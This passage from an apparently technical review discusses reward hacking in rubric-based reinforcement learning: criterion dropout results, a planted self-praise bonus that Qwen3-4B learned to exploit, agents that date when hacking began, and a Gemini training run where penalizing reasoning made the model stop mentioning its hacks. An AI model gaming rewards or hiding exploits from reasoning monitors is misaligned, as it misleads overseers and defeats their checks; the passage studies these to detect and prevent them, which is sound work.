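| ResearchQA, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. In every row, the peak without dropout is higher than the late average with it, so a developer who can tell when to stop training would gain more from doing so than from using dropout. Late in the science training, the largest policy's answers without dropout consisted mostly of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

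Most of these figures come from single runs. When the researchers ran the medical training of the 4-billion-parameter policy with 50% dropout a second time, the policy averaged 23.1 instead of 26.2, which is no better than without dropout. The medical gains, which never exceed 3 points, are therefore uncertain. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest policy on ResearchQA are more convincing.

A second version of the method, block dropout, removes similar criteria together. If two criteria state the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one remains and keeps rewarding the same behavior. Removing them as a block raises the chance of losing both to 50%. Block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six comparisons, but the 2.8-point gain comes from the second medical runs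 of the 4-billion-parameter policy. In the first runs, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower.

Two other settings did worse than no dropout on the medical prompts. Removing 60% of the criteria gave a late average of 27.7, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Upweighting the criteria on which rollouts differed most gave 27.0. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrates the reward on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. DR Tulu's rule for keeping criteria, which favors those whose scores vary most, could have the same effect. These differences are again small enough to be due to chance.

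### Planting a known flaw in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when hacking begins or which flaw caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a flaw to the reward themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B on its ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever its output contained a chosen feature. The four features were particular words, good wishes to the user, praise for its own answer and a three-part format. Each run used one feature and either HealthBench or VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset.

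The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs. The researchers dated the start of the exploitation to the first update at which both the average bonus and the feature's frequency in top-scoring outputs passed set thresholds. They also used an odds ratio to measure how closely each feature was associated with good outputs during the first 60 updates. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in good and poor outputs. If 10% of good outputs and 20% of poor ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (10/90) / (20/80), or 0.44.

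| Dataset and feature | Odds ratio | Onset of hacking (update) |
|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct, three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench, particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench, good wishes | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct, particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

The policy took much longer to exploit features that were rare in good outputs, probably because rewarding good outputs initially made those features even rarer. Filters for derived criteria, such as RLCER's, discard features that are rare in correct outputs, so the spurious criteria that survive are the kind the policy exploited soonest here. Six runs of one small model are limited evidence, but the pattern held when the researchers changed the size of the bonus.

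Once hacking began, the feature's frequency rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 updates in every run except the one with the three-part format. The untrained policy produced that format only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The bonus for self-praise did the clearest damage. Training on HealthBench raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with this one. On IFBench, which tests instruction following, the policy scored 31.7 before training on VerInstruct, 33.3 after training without a bonus, and 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus. This drop did not show up on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a model compares answers, where the policy trained with the bonus scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training.

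Wang and colleagues then built an agent to find when the hacking began from the training logs. It could read the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores, but had no information about the bonus. The agent compared early and late outputs, proposed an exploit, counted how often it occurred and narrowed down when it started. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 updates. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 when running on the same model. A simpler monitor, which read reasoning traces and answers at 16 fixed points, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Every run in this test contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

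### Turning exploits into criteria

Developers can also respond to an exploit by writing a criterion against it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on open-ended tasks with thousands of rubrics and wrote new criteria from exploits they had observed. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a second case, from AdvancedIF, the source of Rao and Callison-Burch's prompts. Its developers added criteria after their models learned to fool the judge with long evaluations of their own answers.

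Such criteria add some of the penalties missing from rubrics that mostly reward responses for what they include. But, as *RubricArmor* points out about all rubrics that change during training, they respond only to what the policy has already done. If an exploit spreads as fast as those in Wang and colleagues' runs, a developer who reviews outputs every few hundred updates may find that most outputs already contain it.

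### Penalties that reach the written reasoning

Penalizing an exploit can also teach the policy to stop mentioning the exploit. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

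During training, features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, while terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. A developer who only searched the reasoning for those terms would have concluded that hacking was declining. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46.

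In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore the most likely reason the model stopped mentioning its hacks when the grader could see its reasoning, although the evidence is one small run and one comparison. The effect may also vary between developers. Cheng notes that Gemini models control what they write in their reasoning better than OpenAI's models do, which could make it easier for them to leave things out.

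Dragan and Popa use the accident to illustrate why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The same risk applies when a judge checks a reasoning trace against a derived criterion such as "does not guess the answer". The policy can earn the same reward by guessing less often or by no longer writing that it is guessing. If a criterion requires a step, the policy has to write something to meet it, but that step may have no effect on the answer, as Zhao and colleagues found for many steps in maths traces.

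A developer who wants to use reasoning traces to detect hacking is safest hiding them from the judge and rewarding only the final output. This would rule out rewarding each step separately, which gave Xie and colleagues their best results on maths problems.
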